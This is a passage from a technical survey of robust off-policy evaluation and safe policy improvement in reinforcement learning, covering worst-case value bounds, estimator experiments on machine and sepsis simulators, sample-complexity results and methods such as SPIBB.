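The lower limit also improves the estimate of how large a change would reverse a decision. With unlimited data, running the machine beats an alternative worth 4 up to Λ = 1.67, as in the first section. With 10,000 recorded steps, the lower limit stays above 4 up to Λ = 1.59. With 100 steps, it does so only up to about Λ = 1.01, which leaves almost no room for the environment to change. The analyst can search over as many values of Λ as needed without correcting for repeated tests, because the search can overstate the break-even Λ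 only if the lower limit is too high at the true break-even Λ.

### When the threshold is wrong

If the Q-function is correct, a wrong threshold makes the bound looser but leaves it valid. As in robust fitted Q-evaluation, an error in the threshold can only lower the average value of the next state. The term in square brackets therefore averages zero for every state and action when the threshold is correct, and zero or less when it is wrong. Because the density ratio is never negative, the correction can only lower the estimate.

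The table shows this for the machine at Λ = 2, with the correct Q-function and density ratio and unlimited data.

| Threshold for a working machine | Resulting bound |
|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.93 |
| 3.4 | 3.38 |
| 3.571 (correct) | 3.571 |
| 4.0 | 2.19 |

A wrong density ratio would change the size of these errors but not their direction. The bound therefore remains valid even if both the threshold and the density ratio are wrong.

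Bennett and colleagues prove a similar result for a Q-function that is wrong only because of the threshold. Fixing the threshold at 3 and solving the resulting Bellman equation exactly gives a working machine a value of 3.27. The expression in square brackets then averages zero, so the density ratio makes no difference, and 3.27 is again a valid bound.

Neither result protects against a Q-function that is too high. In the earlier example, with a fitted value of 4, a density ratio half its correct size would remove only half of the error, leaving a bound of 3.79, which is above the true worst case. Regression models can easily make such mistakes, for example in states with few records.

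### A simulated control problem

The first experiment uses the process with a state between 0 and 5, where rewards fall as the state rises. The target policy gives up a little reward to push the state down whenever it reaches 2, while the behaviour policy usually does so from 1.5 upward. Because lower states are always better, Bennett and colleagues know the worst kernel exactly and can compute the true worst-case value by simulation, which is rarely possible in robust evaluation.

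Bennett and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times with 20,000 records each, fitting the nuisance functions on one half and computing the estimates on the other. The table gives the mean squared error and its standard deviation for an estimator that uses only the Q-function, one that uses only the density ratio, and the orthogonal estimator, which combines them. As in all their results, values are multiplied by 1 − γ, so they lie between 0 and 1.

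| Λ | Q-function only | Density ratio only | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000240 ± 0.000170 | 0.002722 ± 0.002266 | 0.000005 ± 0.000006 |
| 2 | 0.004053 ± 0.001329 | 0.003584 ± 0.002311 | 0.003244 ± 0.000600 |
| 4 | 0.009799 ± 0.005172 | 0.013862 ± 0.009228 | 0.008721 ± 0.002543 |
| 8 | 0.006247 ± 0.003980 | 0.052643 ± 0.050839 | 0.005713 ± 0.002730 |

Without an adversary, the orthogonal estimator's error is about one fiftieth of the error from the Q-function alone. With an adversary, it is only 9% to 20% lower, and the differences are small compared with the spread. The experiment therefore strongly supports the correction in ordinary evaluation, but only weakly supports it in the robust problem it was designed for.

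The density ratio may also look worse than it has to. Bennett and colleagues multiply each reward by both the density ratio and the transition weight ξ. Rewards here depend only on the state and action, and ξ averages 1 for each state-action pair if the threshold is correct, so ξ is unnecessary, and it adds bias if the threshold is wrong. At Λ = 8, a threshold that includes a sixth of the next states instead of a ninth would inflate the estimate by 44%.

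For all three estimators, Bennett and colleagues fitted the nuisance functions five times on each dataset and reported the 80th percentile of the resulting estimates, roughly the second highest. They explain that the estimates tend to be too low, especially when a network trains badly. Choosing a high estimate is reasonable if every fit errs on the low side. But if the fits were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the second highest of five would be too high 81% of the time. The theorems do not cover this selection, so an analyst who wants a dependable lower limit should check the direction of the errors before copying it.

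### Sepsis treatment in a simulator

Researchers often train treatment policies in simulators, but real patients may respond differently. In their second experiment, Bennett and colleagues address this problem using a sepsis simulator that other researchers had trained on MIMIC-III. The simulator has 46 state variables and 24 actions. The reward is 1 when a patient recovers and goes home, 0 when a patient dies and 0.5 for every other step. A new patient arrives whenever a treatment ends, and the discount factor is 0.95.

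The behaviour policy was trained for 16,000 steps, to represent reasonably good current practice. The target policy was trained for only 1,600, to represent a risky new candidate. The dataset contained 20,000 consecutive transitions. The table shows the median of five fits to this one dataset, excluding impossible estimates outside the range 0 to 1. Each spread is half the distance between the 20th and 80th percentiles.

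| Λ | Q-function only | Density ratio only | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.546 ± 0.003 | 0.386 ± 0.087 | 0.532 ± 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.454 ± 0.040 | 0.534 ± 0.141 | 0.515 ± 0.036 |
| 4 | 0.381 ± 0.077 | 0.287 ± 0.106 | 0.338 ± 0.086 |

The true value at Λ = 1 is 0.532 ± 0.002. The orthogonal estimate matches it, while the Q-function estimate is stable but wrong, at 0.546. These results come from only one dataset, and the spreads measure how much the estimates vary with the starting point of training, not with which patients are in the data.

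For larger Λ, the true values are unknown. The estimate from the density ratio rises between Λ = 1 and Λ = 2, which a true worst-case value cannot do. Bennett and colleagues conclude from the orthogonal estimates that the policy is not very sensitive to changes at Λ = 2 but very sensitive at Λ = 4.

On this reward scale, a value of 0.5 means that deaths and recoveries are equally common. At Λ = 2, the estimate from the Q-function is below 0.5. The orthogonal estimate is slightly above it, but its spread extends below 0.5, so it is hard to say whether the policy would still save more patients than it lost. At Λ = 4, a value of 0.338 would mean that a patient died on at least 32% of all steps, with each step weighted by its discount. Patients would typically die within about three steps. This severe result could be due to what the adversary can do or to the downward bias seen in the first experiment.

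### Has anyone measured the coverage?

Bennett and colleagues report squared errors and spreads, which do not directly show whether the standard error is large enough. They do not report how often their confidence limits hold.

The first experiment offers some indirect evidence. At Λ = 2, the squared errors of the orthogonal estimator average 0.0032 with a standard deviation of 0.0006, so a typical estimate misses the true worst-case value by 0.05 to 0.06. Bennett and colleagues say that the estimates were consistently valid, which means they were too low. The estimates vary between replications by only about 0.005. If the standard error is about that large, a two-sided 95% interval would extend 0.01 in each direction and nearly always miss the true value. A one-sided lower limit would nearly always hold, but mainly because the estimates are biased downward. With 20,000 records and a single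 state variable, the large-sample theory therefore does not yet seem to describe the estimator well for Λ above 1.

Other researchers have measured coverage for easier problems. Yang and colleagues proved that estimates of the best achievable worst-case value are asymptotically normal for total variation, χ² and Kullback-Leibler sets, and coverage in their simulations matched the theory in large samples. They assumed a finite number of states and the ability to draw new samples for every state and action. In ordinary off-policy evaluation, Wang and colleagues found that their bootstrap intervals may be too narrow in small samples if the target policy differs greatly from the behaviour policy. Robust evaluation is harder still, because the worst-case kernel moves the process even further from the data.

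Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL*, prove a similar result for an algorithm that learns the best robust policy from one simulated transition per state and action at each step. They replace the exact minimum over a small Kullback-Leibler set with the mean of the next state's value minus √(2ρ) times its standard deviation. This approximation is much faster to compute but is not always a lower bound. For the machine with ρ = 0.0444, it gives 3.70, while the true worst-case value is 3.571. With γ = 0.9, their guarantee applies only to values of ρ below about 0.006. A confidence interval from this method therefore covers the approximate value, and the analyst has to account for the approximation error separately.

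A coverage study for Bennett and colleagues' estimator would not be difficult. Their first simulation already provides the true worst-case value, so it would be enough to generate several hundred datasets and count how often the lower confidence limit exceeds that value. The study should also check the coverage of two-sided intervals, since a biased estimator can pass the one-sided test.

### Records that depend on one another

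The theory assumes independent transitions. In the first experiment, Bennett and colleagues approximated independence by keeping only every tenth step. The sepsis data, like real medical records, consist of consecutive steps.

Dependence between observations affects the standard error less than one might expect. With the correct nuisance functions, each correction term averages zero given the current state and action, whatever happened before. Successive terms are therefore uncorrelated even if they come from the same patient. In the machine example, once the current state and action are known, knowing that the machine survived yesterday doesn't help predict whether it will fail today.

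The greater danger is in fitting the nuisance functions. Neighbouring records contain similar information, so fitting a Q-function to 20,000 consecutive steps may give a less accurate result than fitting it to 20,000 independent ones. Cross-fitting also works less well if records from the same patient end up in both halves. Splitting by patient avoids this. For a single long history, an analyst could use the separated blocks of Kallus and Uehara.

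The single-trajectory lower limit from *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* also covers a policy learned from the same data, whereas Bennett and colleagues' interval is for a policy chosen in advance. However, the lower limit accounts only for sampling error.

### Rare states that become common

The data must also contain enough examples of the states reached under the worst kernel. A density ratio set keeps impossible transitions impossible, but increases in risk at each step multiply. If a complication develops only after three deteriorations in a row, each with a probability of 5%, it affects one patient in 8,000. With Λ = 4, each deterioration can have a probability of 20%, and the complication then affects one in 125.

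The complication has become 64 times as common. Among 20,000 patients, we would expect only two or three to reach it, and each would receive a very large weight. A normal approximation is unreliable with so few cases, and the standard error may be much too small if the data contain none. Bennett and colleagues assume that the density ratio is bounded, which excludes infinite weights, but a bound of 64 is already large. An analyst can check how much of the total weight falls on a few records. If a large share does, collecting more data on the states in those records would help more than improving the estimator.

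### What Λ can represent

The standard error treats Λ as known. If the true kernel lies outside the uncertainty set, collecting more records will not make the lower limit trustworthy.

An analyst concerned about confounding may prefer to start with Γ. Because Λ may depend on the state and action, one safe choice is the upper limit β = π_b + Γ(1 − π_b) from the previous section. For the operators who ran the machine half the time, Γ = 2 gives Λ = 1.5 and the earlier bound of 4.255. Setting Λ equal to Γ would give 3.571, which is also valid but unnecessarily pessimistic. The formula requires the behaviour policy, and Bennett and colleagues' standard error does not allow for errors in estimating it.

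Bennett and colleagues contrast their sharp bounds with those of Bruns-Smith and Zhou, which can be loose when there are more than two actions. The two methods start from different assumptions, so the comparison needs care. A bound can be sharp for a given Λ and still be loose for the confounding that led the analyst to choose that Λ. For single decisions, Hess and colleagues avoid having to translate confounding into Λ by stating their assumption in terms of past actions.

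*Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) uses no sensitivity parameter. It makes assumptions about when confounding can occur, derives limits for each step from the records, and proves that these limits combine into the exact range of values for a treatment plan. The analyst does not have to choose Λ but must defend the timing assumptions. The method is meant for confounded records, so it does not replace a bound on how much a hospital might change next year.

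The confidence limit stays valid for a future change that links many states, but it may be too pessimistic because the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular. The limit could fail, even with a large Λ, if a confounder such as an undiagnosed heart condition lasts from one treatment decision to the next.

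## How many samples worst-case evaluation needs

Bennett and colleagues compute their confidence limit from a fixed set of records. With a simulator of the nominal kernel, an analyst can instead sample the next state for any state and action as often as necessary. The relevant measure is then the sample complexity, the number of samples needed to estimate the worst-case value to within a chosen error ε. In *Finite-Sample Analysis of Policy Evaluation for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Mondal and Aggarwal (2025) derived the first bound on this number for a fixed policy judged by its long-run average reward. Their algorithm keeps a table of values and adjusts it slightly after each batch of samples, without storing an estimate of the kernel.

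### When one sampled next state is enough

Each adjustment needs an estimate of the lowest average next-state value that the adversary can reach. For a contamination set in which the adversary controls a share δ of the probability, a single sampled next state s′ is enough:

$$(1-\delta)\,v(s')+\delta\min_{x}v(x)$$

The worst case is linear in the nominal probabilities, so this estimate is correct on average. Computing the minimum requires no samples because the table already holds a value for every state.

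Total variation and Wasserstein sets are harder. Suppose a failed machine returns to work with probability 0.5 at each step, and a total variation adversary can move up to 0.05 of the probability. The worst-case probability of repair is then 0.45. An analyst who treats one sampled next state as the whole distribution gets 0.95 if the machine was repaired and 0 if it was not, because there is then no repair probability to remove. These estimates average 0.475 instead of 0.45. The average falls to 0.4625 with two samples and 0.453 with four.

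These errors are unsafe because they tend to make the worst case look better than it is. For both kinds of set, the worst-case value is the maximum of several linear functions of the nominal probabilities, so it is convex in those probabilities. By Jensen's inequality, the average estimate from a finite sample is never below the true worst-case value and is usually above it.

### Multilevel Monte Carlo

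Drawing thousands of samples for every estimate would reduce this bias, but the algorithm needs a new estimate for each state and action in every round. Multilevel Monte Carlo gets almost the same reduction from a few samples on average. Xu and colleagues use a version with a cap N on the number of levels:

1. Toss a fair coin until it lands heads, and let n be the number of tails, or N if there are more than N.
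2. Draw 2ⁿ⁺¹ next states from the simulator.
3. Compute the worst case from all of these samples, and subtract the average of the worst cases computed from each half separately.
4. Divide the difference by the probability of getting this n, and add the worst case computed from the first sample alone.

On average, the difference in step 3 equals the change in the estimate when the sample doubles from 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ⁺¹. Dividing by the probability of n compensates for how rarely larger values of n occur. The changes then add up, so the final estimate has the same mean as one computed from 2ᴺ⁺¹ samples. With N = 10, that is 2,048 samples, but the method draws only 12 on average.

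In the repair example, n is 0 with probability 1/2, and the analyst then draws two samples. If they agree, the difference is zero. If only one shows a repair, the worst-case value is 0.45 for the pair and the average of the worst-case values for the two halves is 0.475. The difference is −0.025, and dividing by 1/2, the probability that n is 0, gives −0.05. Averaged over all outcomes, the n = 0 case lowers the estimate by 0.0125, which equals the drop from 0.475 to 0.4625.

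With a fair coin, the method needs N + 2 samples on average. Level n needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ samples and occurs with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so each level below the cap adds one sample to the average, and the last level adds two. Earlier versions had no cap and chose large values of n more often, so their expected number of samples was infinite. A coin biased towards small n would make the expected number finite even without a cap, but the variance could then be infinite because the method would divide the rare large corrections by very small probabilities.

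For a total variation radius σ, Xu and colleagues bound the remaining bias by

$$6\Big(1+\frac1\sigma\Big)\,2^{-N/2}\,\big(\max v-\min v\big).$$

The variance grows only in proportion to N. The bounds for Wasserstein sets are the same except that they lack the factor 1 + 1/σ. This factor is 21 when σ = 0.05 and grows without limit as the adversary gets weaker, which is odd, because the problem then approaches ordinary estimation. The factor seems to be an artefact of the proof. In Zhong and Ye's running-total formula, an error in the nominal row changes each running total by at most the size of that error for any σ, so a bound without the factor is possible.

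### What replaces the discount factor

In a discounted problem, each round of the Bellman recursion multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The long-run average reward g has no discount factor, and its robust Bellman equation is

$$v(s)+g=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\min_{u\in\mathcal U_{sa}}\sum_{s'}u(s')\,v(s')\Big].$$

Adding a constant to every v(s) leaves the equation true, so only the differences between states matter.

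Under the nominal kernel, the repairable machine from the earlier sections works 83.3% of the time. If the adversary may move 0.05 of the probability in each row, the chance of failure rises from 0.1 to 0.15, the chance of repair falls from 0.5 to 0.45, and the machine works only 75% of the time. Let h be the value of a working machine minus that of a failed one. Each round replaces h with 1 + 0.4h, which gives 1, 1.4, 1.56 and so on, and converges to 1.667. Each round multiplies the error by 0.4 because the effect of the starting state fades at that rate. A working machine works at the next step with probability 0.85 and a failed one with probability 0.45, a difference of 0.4.

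With more states, a single round may not reduce the spread of the differences at all. Consider a machine that always goes from new to worn and from worn to broken, and that a repair makes new or worn with equal probability. Suppose two guesses differ by 0 in the worn state, 1 in the broken state and 0.5 in the new state. After one round they differ by 0 in the new state and 1 in the worn state, so the spread is still 1. It takes three rounds to guarantee that the spread falls by at least half.

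Xu and colleagues solve this by measuring differences in a way that looks ahead:

$$\|x\|_{\text{ext}}=\sup_{k\ge0}\ \sup_{Q_1,\dots,Q_k}\alpha^{-k}\,\big\|Q_k\cdots Q_1x\big\|_2$$

Here x is the difference between two guesses. Each Q is the transition matrix of some kernel in the uncertainty set minus its long-run limit, and α is below 1 but above the fastest growth rate of long products of these matrices. The formula finds the largest size x could have after any number of steps, dividing by α for each step. Applying one Q uses up one of those steps, so it multiplies this norm by at most α. The norm is then used to build a semi-norm, a measure of size that can be zero for some nonzero vectors. This semi-norm is zero only when x is the same in every state, and the robust Bellman rule shrinks it by some factor κ < 1 every round.

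The result requires that, under every kernel in the set, each state can eventually reach every other and the process does not move in a fixed cycle. For contamination sets, only the nominal kernel needs this property. For total variation sets, the radius must also be less than b/m, where m is a number of steps after which every state can follow every other and b is the smallest of these m-step probabilities. The limit is 0.1 for the repairable machine, since an adversary with that radius could choose a machine that never fails. It is 0.025 for the new, worn and broken machine.

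This condition is very restrictive in large problems. With S states, b cannot exceed 1/S, so a simulator with 1,440 states would need a radius below 0.0007. Although the condition is sufficient but not necessary, the theorem covers only very small changes in most realistic environments.

### The rate

The number of samples needed is at most of the order of

$$\frac{SA\,t^{2}}{\varepsilon^{2}(1-\kappa)^{2}},$$

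with additional logarithmic factors for total variation and Wasserstein sets. S is the number of states, A is the number of actions per state, and t is the longest mixing time under any kernel in the set, meaning roughly how many steps the process takes to forget where it started. After estimating v, the algorithm estimates g by averaging the amounts by which v violates the Bellman equation without g, and this needs about as many samples again.

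The number of samples needed grows as 1/ε², as in ordinary evaluation, and no method can improve on that rate. Xu and colleagues do not claim that the dependence on the other quantities is the best possible. An analyst will rarely know κ or t, so the formula shows how the number of samples grows but not when to stop sampling. The paper includes no experiments.

### Continuous states

A table can't hold a value for every state when the state is continuous, such as the position and speed of a drone. A linear approximation can replace the table, but then the robust Bellman recursion may diverge. Earlier convergence guarantees severely restricted the adversary. One required every density ratio to be below 1/γ, or 1.11 for γ = 0.9, so the adversary could not even double the machine's risk of failure.

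*Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction by changing the uncertainty set. The analyst supplies K generating kernels, such as a drone simulator run with K different wind settings. In each state, the adversary chooses how to mix them, using the same mixture for all actions. These choices form the adversary's policy, which the method improves in small steps using samples. The method estimates the worst-case value to within ε, with high probability, from about 1/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors. The memory it needs does not depend on the size of the state space.

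The theorem assumes discounted, bounded rewards that vary continuously with the state, a finite number of actions, and generating kernels that also vary continuously. Li and colleagues' method also requires samples from every generating kernel, so a simulator of the nominal kernel alone is not enough. If the true worst-case value is not close to a linear combination of the chosen features, some error will remain however many samples are used. The bound also does not cover a wind outside the listed conditions and their mixtures. The method suits a simulator with a few uncertain settings much better than records from a single hospital.

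### Robustness can make estimation cheaper or dearer

An adversary can make a value easier to estimate. The table shows how many recorded working steps it takes to estimate the original machine's value with a standard error of 0.1 when its nominal risk of failure is 1%. The sets are the same sizes as in the earlier comparison of radii.

| Set and size | Records needed |
|---|---|
| No adversary | 5,700 |
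| Contamination, 0.111 | 340 |
| Total variation, 0.1 | 510 |
| χ², 0.111 | 15,100 |
| Density ratio, Λ = 2 | 16,500 |

A total variation adversary adds 0.1 to the risk of failure regardless of the estimated risk, so it leaves any error in the estimate unchanged. The error also matters less because the machine is expected to fail sooner anyway. With a density ratio of 2, the adversary doubles both the risk and the error. The χ² adversary multiplies the error by about 2.6 because its effect on a rare event depends on the square root of the event's probability.

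The same contrast appears in learning a policy. In 2023, Laixi Shi, Gen Li and colleagues compared discounted robust problems with ordinary ones in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*. Up to logarithmic factors, finding a nearly optimal policy takes the following numbers of samples:

| Problem | Order of samples needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) |
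| Total variation, radius σ | SA / ((1 − γ)² max{1 − γ, σ} ε²) |
| χ², radius around 1 | SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) |

With γ = 0.99, learning with a total variation radius of 0.1 takes about a tenth as many samples as the ordinary problem, while a χ² radius of 1 takes about 100 times as many, ignoring constants. Total variation reduces the number of samples because an adversary with radius σ can send the process from any state to the worst one with probability σ at every step. The values of two states can then differ by at most about 1/σ, even if the discounted horizon is much longer.

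### Learning for average reward

A bound on the number of samples needed to learn a policy does not determine how many are needed to estimate that policy's worst-case value. For example, if only one policy is possible, finding the best one requires no samples, but estimating its value still requires some.

For average reward, Chen et al. (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, gave early learning guarantees in terms of the nominal mixing time. Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, have since proved upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors. Their uncertainty sets use total variation with a radius of at most σ in each row, and every policy under every kernel must have a single group of states to which the process keeps returning. The number of samples needed is of the order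 of

$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2}\times\begin{cases}\min\{H_0,H_\sigma\}&\text{if }\varepsilon\gtrsim\sigma H_0,\\[2pt]\min\{H_0,H_\sigma\}+\sigma H_\sigma^2&\text{if }\varepsilon\lesssim\sigma H_0.\end{cases}$$

H₀ and H_σ are spans, the largest differences between the values of two states, in the nominal and robust problems respectively.

The adversary can reduce the best achievable average reward by at most the threshold σH₀. In the repairable machine example, H₀ is 1.667 and σ is 0.05, so the threshold is 0.083, which equals the drop from 83.3% to 75%. If a larger error is acceptable, the analyst can ignore the adversary and learn a policy for the nominal kernel. A smaller target error adds the term σH_σ².

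Earlier bounds grew with the square of a robust span even when the adversary was weak. The new procedures reach the lower rate by converting the problem into a nominal or robust discounted problem with a suitable discount factor. One version requires the spans as input, while the other chooses the type of problem and the discount factor from the data.

If every row has the full radius σ, H_σ is at most 1/σ, by the same argument as in the discounted case. The extra term is then never larger than H_σ. It can dominate when the adversary has less power in some states, because the values of different states can then differ more. Yang and colleagues also show that neither span bounds the other in general, so the robust problem can be hard even when the nominal one is easy.

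### When the dataset is fixed

All these rates assume the analyst can sample any state as often as needed. With a fixed dataset, the number of records in a state depends on the old policy and the nominal kernel, but the number needed depends on how often the worst-case kernel leads to that state.

In the previous section's example, a complication affects one patient in 8,000 under the nominal kernel and one in 125 in the worst case. Suppose outcomes after the complication have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the analyst wants them to contribute no more than 0.001 to the standard error of the policy's worst-case value. The analyst then needs 16 of these outcomes. A simulator can start from the complication and generate them directly, but a hospital would need records of about 128,000 patients to observe that many. In ordinary evaluation, the analyst could almost ignore the complication, because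 an error in its average outcome would change the policy's estimated value by only 1/8,000 as much.

An algorithm that can act in the nominal environment but cannot freely choose its starting state falls between one limited to recorded data and one that can sample from any state. It can try actions missing from the records and steer towards rarely visited states. This fills gaps left by the old policy, but not gaps in states that the nominal kernel rarely or never reaches under any policy.

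In *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025), He, Liu and colleagues study off-dynamics learning, where a policy is trained under one kernel for deployment under another. They measure its difficulty by the largest ratio between how often a policy visits a state in deployment and in training. If this ratio is bounded, their algorithm's average shortfall from the best robust policy tends to zero as training continues, but learning can take exponentially many episodes if the ratio is unbounded.

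A simple example shows why worst-case evaluation can need exponentially many samples. Suppose a robot develops a fault only after 20 warnings in a row, each with a nominal probability of one half whatever the robot does. A total variation adversary with radius 0.4 can raise each probability to 0.9, so the fault occurs in 12% of episodes. In training, it occurs in about one episode in a million. Each additional warning required doubles the number of training episodes needed to see the fault once.

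If rewards cannot be negative, an analyst can assign a value of 0 to any state that has no data. The bound then remains valid, though it may be very pessimistic.

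## Replacing a policy only when the new one is no worse

An organisation that considers a new policy usually has one in use already, and its main worry is that switching will make things worse. Safe policy improvement means replacing the present policy, called the baseline, only if there is strong evidence that the new one performs at least as well. If π_b is the baseline, which usually also produced the records, the condition is

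$$\Pr\big(V(\pi,P)\ge V(\pi_b,P)-\zeta\big)\ge1-\delta,$$

where ζ is the loss that the organisation is willing to risk, ideally zero. If no new policy passes, the baseline stays.

### Choosing a candidate and testing it

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) use a fifth of the recorded episodes to choose a single candidate policy and the rest to test it. The test computes a lower confidence limit for the candidate's value and approves the candidate if this limit reaches a required level, such as the baseline's value. Otherwise the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

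When searching for a candidate, the algorithm predicts the lower limit that the test data would give for each policy it considers. It picks the policy with the highest estimated value among those predicted to pass the test. A policy that relies on rarely recorded actions is a poor candidate, even if it is excellent, because its importance weights would make the limit very low.

Testing many policies on the same data would break the guarantee. If 20 bad policies each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A search over a continuous range of policies compares far more than 20. Splitting the data solves the problem because the test episodes have no influence on which policy is tested.

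The risk of error also grows if a company repeats the procedure as new data arrive. After k rounds, the chance that it has approved at least one bad policy can be as high as kδ. The original paper gave this limit as 2δ, and Thomas (2017) corrected it in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. To keep the total risk at 5% over 20 rounds, the company would need to set δ to 0.25% for each test.

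When there are few episodes, setting some aside for testing leaves little data for selecting a policy. *SNPL* (2025) instead selects and tests policies on the same data. It adds random noise to the selection so that no single record has much influence on which policies are selected, then corrects their confidence limits for the remaining selection bias. If no policy passes, it returns the baseline.

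Thomas and colleagues tried three kinds of confidence limit. On the mountain car problem, the truncated bound from their earlier paper allowed no changes with 50 episodes but allowed some with 900. Searching only among mixtures of the old policy and a new one reduced the 900 episodes to 400, because the search was less likely to pick a policy that merely looked good in the training data. Bootstrap limits allowed improvements after as few as 50 episodes. With δ set to 5%, fewer than 0.6% of the approvals in mountain car were mistakes, and none were in a small gridworld or an advertising simulation.

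These experiments used an estimate of the baseline's value as the required level. If that estimate is too low, a policy slightly worse than the baseline can pass with probability greater than δ.

### Comparing both policies in the same environment

An analyst could allow for uncertainty about the baseline by computing an interval for each policy and switching only if the new policy's lower limit is above the old policy's upper limit. This can reject a policy that is certainly better. Suppose there are only two possible environments:

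| | Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|---|
| New policy | 6 | 10 |
| Old policy | 5 | 9 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the new policy has a return of 6 in environment A and 10 in environment B, while the old policy has returns of 5 and 9. The new policy is better by 1 in either environment, but a test that requires the two ranges not to overlap would reject it. The same test would reject the old policy when compared with itself. The problem is that the test compares the new policy's return in A with the old policy's return in B, although both policies would face the same environment.

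Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, compare the policies under one kernel at a time and maximise the worst-case difference:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{U\in\mathcal U}\big[V(\pi,U)-V(\pi_b,U)\big]$$

The result is never negative, because keeping the baseline gives a difference of zero. If the uncertainty set contains the true kernel, the chosen policy is at least as good as the baseline.

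With an sa-rectangular set, comparing two policies jointly improves on comparing their separate intervals only when both policies use some of the same uncertain transitions. In an example by Petrik and colleagues, the policies differ in a state whose transitions are known and then take the same action in a state whose transitions are very uncertain. The new policy's worst value is −9 and the old policy's best is 10, but the new policy is better by 1 whatever those transitions are. If the policies shared no uncertain transitions, the adversary could harm one and help the other independently, so both comparisons would give the same answer.

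The best policy may also have to randomise, even with an sa-rectangular set. Suppose one change to the baseline adds 1 to the return in environment A and nothing in B, while another adds nothing in A and 1 in B. Neither change guarantees an improvement, but choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees an average gain of 1/2.

### Why the comparison is hard to compute

With an sa-rectangular set, it is easy to find the worst case for one policy but hard to find it for the difference between two policies. Where both policies use the same uncertain transition, the adversary has to choose one row of transition probabilities that lowers the new policy's value more than the old policy's. The best choice in one state then depends on the choices in others.

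Petrik and colleagues state that the problem is NP-hard. In their work on policy portfolios, Engelen and colleagues point out that the 2016 proof needed a restriction on the policies, and they prove hardness without it. Their proof encodes a logical formula and lets the adversary set a separate truth value for each occurrence of a variable. The proof uses one policy to check whether these values satisfy the formula and the other to check whether all occurrences of each variable have the same value. The adversary can make the difference as large as possible only if the formula has a solution.

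It isn't even enough to check the extreme environments. An example by Engelen and colleagues amounts to the following. An attempt at some task fails with an unknown probability x between 0 and 1. The old policy tries again after a failure, while the new one gives up. A success at the first attempt is worth 1, and each retry multiplies the value of success by 1/4. The old policy is then better by

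$$\frac{1-x}{1-x/4}-(1-x)=\frac{x(1-x)}{4-x}.$$

This is zero at x = 0, where nobody needs to retry, and at x = 1, where retrying is useless. In between, the new policy is worse, by up to 0.072 at x ≈ 0.54, so an analyst who checked only the two extremes would wrongly approve it.

Petrik and colleagues therefore use an approximation that treats the baseline's transitions as known exactly. This makes the baseline's value a constant and the problem an ordinary robust MDP. The approximation is reasonable if the baseline produced a large dataset, since the data then cover its actions best, but it has no proof of safety. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) object in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* that if the baseline takes every action with some probability, the assumption removes all the uncertainty, and the method treats the estimated model as correct.

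In the 2016 experiments, the approximation did much better than the alternatives when data were scarce. One test modelled customers using a website, and another modelled energy trading with a battery. In the battery problem, only movements between ten price levels were uncertain, so the method could change the policy at common prices and keep the baseline at rare ones. Solving the estimated model without allowing for error sometimes gave policies much worse than the baseline. The results are averages over 40 runs for the website and only five for the battery, too few to show how often the method fails.

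### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche and colleagues avoid the hard optimisation with a simple rule. Their method, SPIBB, counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the data. If a pair occurs fewer than N times, the new policy must take that action in that state with the same probability as the baseline. It can redistribute only the remaining probability.

If the baseline chooses among three treatments with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the third has too few records, SPIBB keeps the third at 0.2 and gives the remaining 0.8 to whichever of the other two looks better in the estimated model. Repeating this in every state until the policy stops changing gives the best policy under the estimated model among those that keep the baseline's probabilities for treatments with too few records.

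With S states, A actions and values between −V_max and V_max, the new policy satisfies the condition at the start of this section with

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac2N\ln\frac{2SA\,2^{S}}{\delta}}-\big[V(\pi,\hat P)-V(\pi_b,\hat P)\big],$$

where P̂ is the estimated kernel. The expression in square brackets is the improvement that the estimated model predicts.

This bound is far too loose to use. Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a grid with 25 states and four actions, where values lie between 0 and 1, but with γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and N = 20, the square-root term allows a loss of about 128. In practice, people choose N by experiment, so the case for using SPIBB depends on how well it performs in tests.

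On the grid, the baseline had a value of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets for each setting and looked at the worst 1% of the learned policies as well as the average. Ordinary learning from the estimated model improved the average but often produced terrible policies, even from large datasets, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that one or two lucky outcomes could make them look excellent. A standard robust MDP did even worse, because its policies kept the agent in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of moving it toward the goal. SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline even in its worst runs, except with a low N and only ten episodes.

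"Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping" also adapts SPIBB to neural networks for a simulated helicopter. Without the SPIBB rule, the learned policies were worse than the baseline on average. With it, the average improved for any N of at least 1, but the worst 10% of runs improved only when N was 8 or more. A variant that is also allowed to lower the probability of rarely recorded actions usually did better than the original on the finite problems, though it has no guarantee.

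### How the guarantees have tightened

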